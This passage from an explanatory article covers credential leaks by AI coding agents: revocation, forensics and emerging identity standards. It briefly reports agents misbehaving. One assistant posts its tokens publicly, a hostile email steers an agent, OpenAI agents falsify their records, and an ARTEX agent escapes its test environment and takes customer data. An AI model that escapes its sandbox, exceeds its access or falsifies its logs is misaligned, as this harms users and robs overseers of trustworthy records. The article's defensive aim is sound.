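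| Google refresh token without Gmail access | Keeps working | Removing the app's access |
| GitHub personal access token | Keeps working | Deleting it in GitHub's settings |
| SSH key | Keeps working | Removing the public half from every server and account |
| API key or application secret | Keeps working | Revoking it at the provider |

An access token may also keep working until it expires, even after the owner revokes the associated refresh token.

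If the developer learns that her assistant posted its tokens in a public issue, she should revoke them before deleting the issue, since somebody may already have a copy. Next, she should remove the assistant's access to her mailbox and sign out every session there, because anyone who can read her mail can reset her other passwords. Then she should replace every credential that the GitHub token could have been used to reach, including the secrets in her build jobs, starting with those that can publish software. If malware took the tokens, she has to do all this from a clean computer.

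Help Net Security advises finding out which applications depend on a credential before replacing it, so that the replacement doesn't cause an outage. That is sensible, but nobody can do it in five minutes, so a company needs a list of these applications before a leak happens. For its most powerful credentials, it should probably accept an outage rather than delay the replacement.

Revoking the stolen credential may not remove the intruder. In October 2026 a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state used credentials stolen from ConnectWise, a software company whose applications had access to many customers' Microsoft accounts. The group signed in with them more than 200 times in under four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. At one customer, an application gave itself the highest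 administrator role, and the intruders added new secrets that would have stayed valid until 2028. Revoking the stolen credential would have left those changes in place, so the owner also has to look for keys, accounts and roles added during the exposure.

She should also test that the old credential no longer works. Cline's team deleted the wrong token. Microsoft appears not to have replaced its stolen build secrets after someone used them in May 2026 to publish malicious Python packages. The same attacker apparently used them again to compromise 73 more repositories, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*.

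Being able to cancel all access tokens at once saves time. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a chatbot service, to copy data from more than 700 organisations. Hyrax writes that cancelling all the tokens in one operation contained the breach. But by Adversa AI's timeline, the attackers exported data from 8 to 18 August, so the mass cancellation on 20 August prevented further use of the tokens but came too late to stop the theft.

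### One name in the log

To find out what the intruder did, the developer would have to separate his actions from her own and from the agent's normal work. She may not be able to do this from the service's log, because it records the identity attached to the credential, and that identity is hers if the agent used her login. The agent also runs on her laptop, so its actions and hers come from the same internet address.

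Some logs give more detail. Microsoft says Azure Key Vault can record a user, an application, or a user together with the application that acted for her. In the last case, an investigator can tell that a request came through the assistant. But if the assistant ran a command in a terminal where she was already logged in, the command may look exactly like one she typed. No service log contains the email that prompted the assistant to act.

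The harness's transcript does contain it. An investigator can match the transcript with the service's log by time. If a request appears in the log but not in the transcript, either the owner made it herself or someone else had the token. This works only if the transcript is complete and the agent can't change it. An agent with a shell can often edit files under its owner's account, and the agents at OpenAI falsified parts of their records. NIST wants a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter, so the transcript has to be stored somewhere else. Transcripts can also contain passwords, so keeping transcripts longer creates another place from which secrets can leak.

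Detection can also fail simply because it is slow. In November 2026 the developer platform WorkOS confirmed that an outside researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped its test environment and taken customer data from an internal sales tool. According to Help Net Security, the company admitted it had been slow to notice the unauthorised requests. It then replaced the credentials for connected services and blocked access to its internal tools from the internet.

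### The standards

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. The most relevant work for credentials is a project at its cybersecurity centre, whose concept paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever started it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should step in when more is at stake. The agent's permissions should also be separate from the model's decisions about what to try.

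These principles settle the identity dispute in favour of a separate identity, with delegation keeping the link to the user. They are a design target rather than a specification for testing products. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and it plans demonstrations followed by a practice guide.

In the same month, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as guidance for companies that train and test frontier models. Parnes objects that the practices leave out identity and token logs, which the victims of such an agent would need. The practices refer to NIST's token guidelines, which cover logging, but these help only victims who already follow them.

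At the IETF, working groups are adapting existing protocols. One draft defines transaction tokens, which are short-lived and signed. They carry the user's identity and the purpose of the original request through a chain of services, so that the last service can check who made the request. Another draft lets a company's login system confirm an employee's identity when her agent connects to an outside application, so the company can grant or cancel the connection in one place. A separate group, WIMSE, is developing identities for programs that run across several systems. Until the IETF publishes the drafts as standards, they can change or expire, and products that follow different versions may not work together.

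MCP's authorisation rules matter sooner, because so many agents already use the protocol. The November 2025 revision requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and requires that server to reject tokens issued for any other. It also forbids a server from passing the client's token on to another service. These rules address a confused-deputy problem, in which one server uses a token that the user meant for another. They don't stop a hostile email from making the agent call a server with a valid token for that server.

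The rules are also optional, and they apply to servers that an agent reaches over the web. Many developers run MCP servers on their own machines, and under the specification, those servers should take credentials from the environment.
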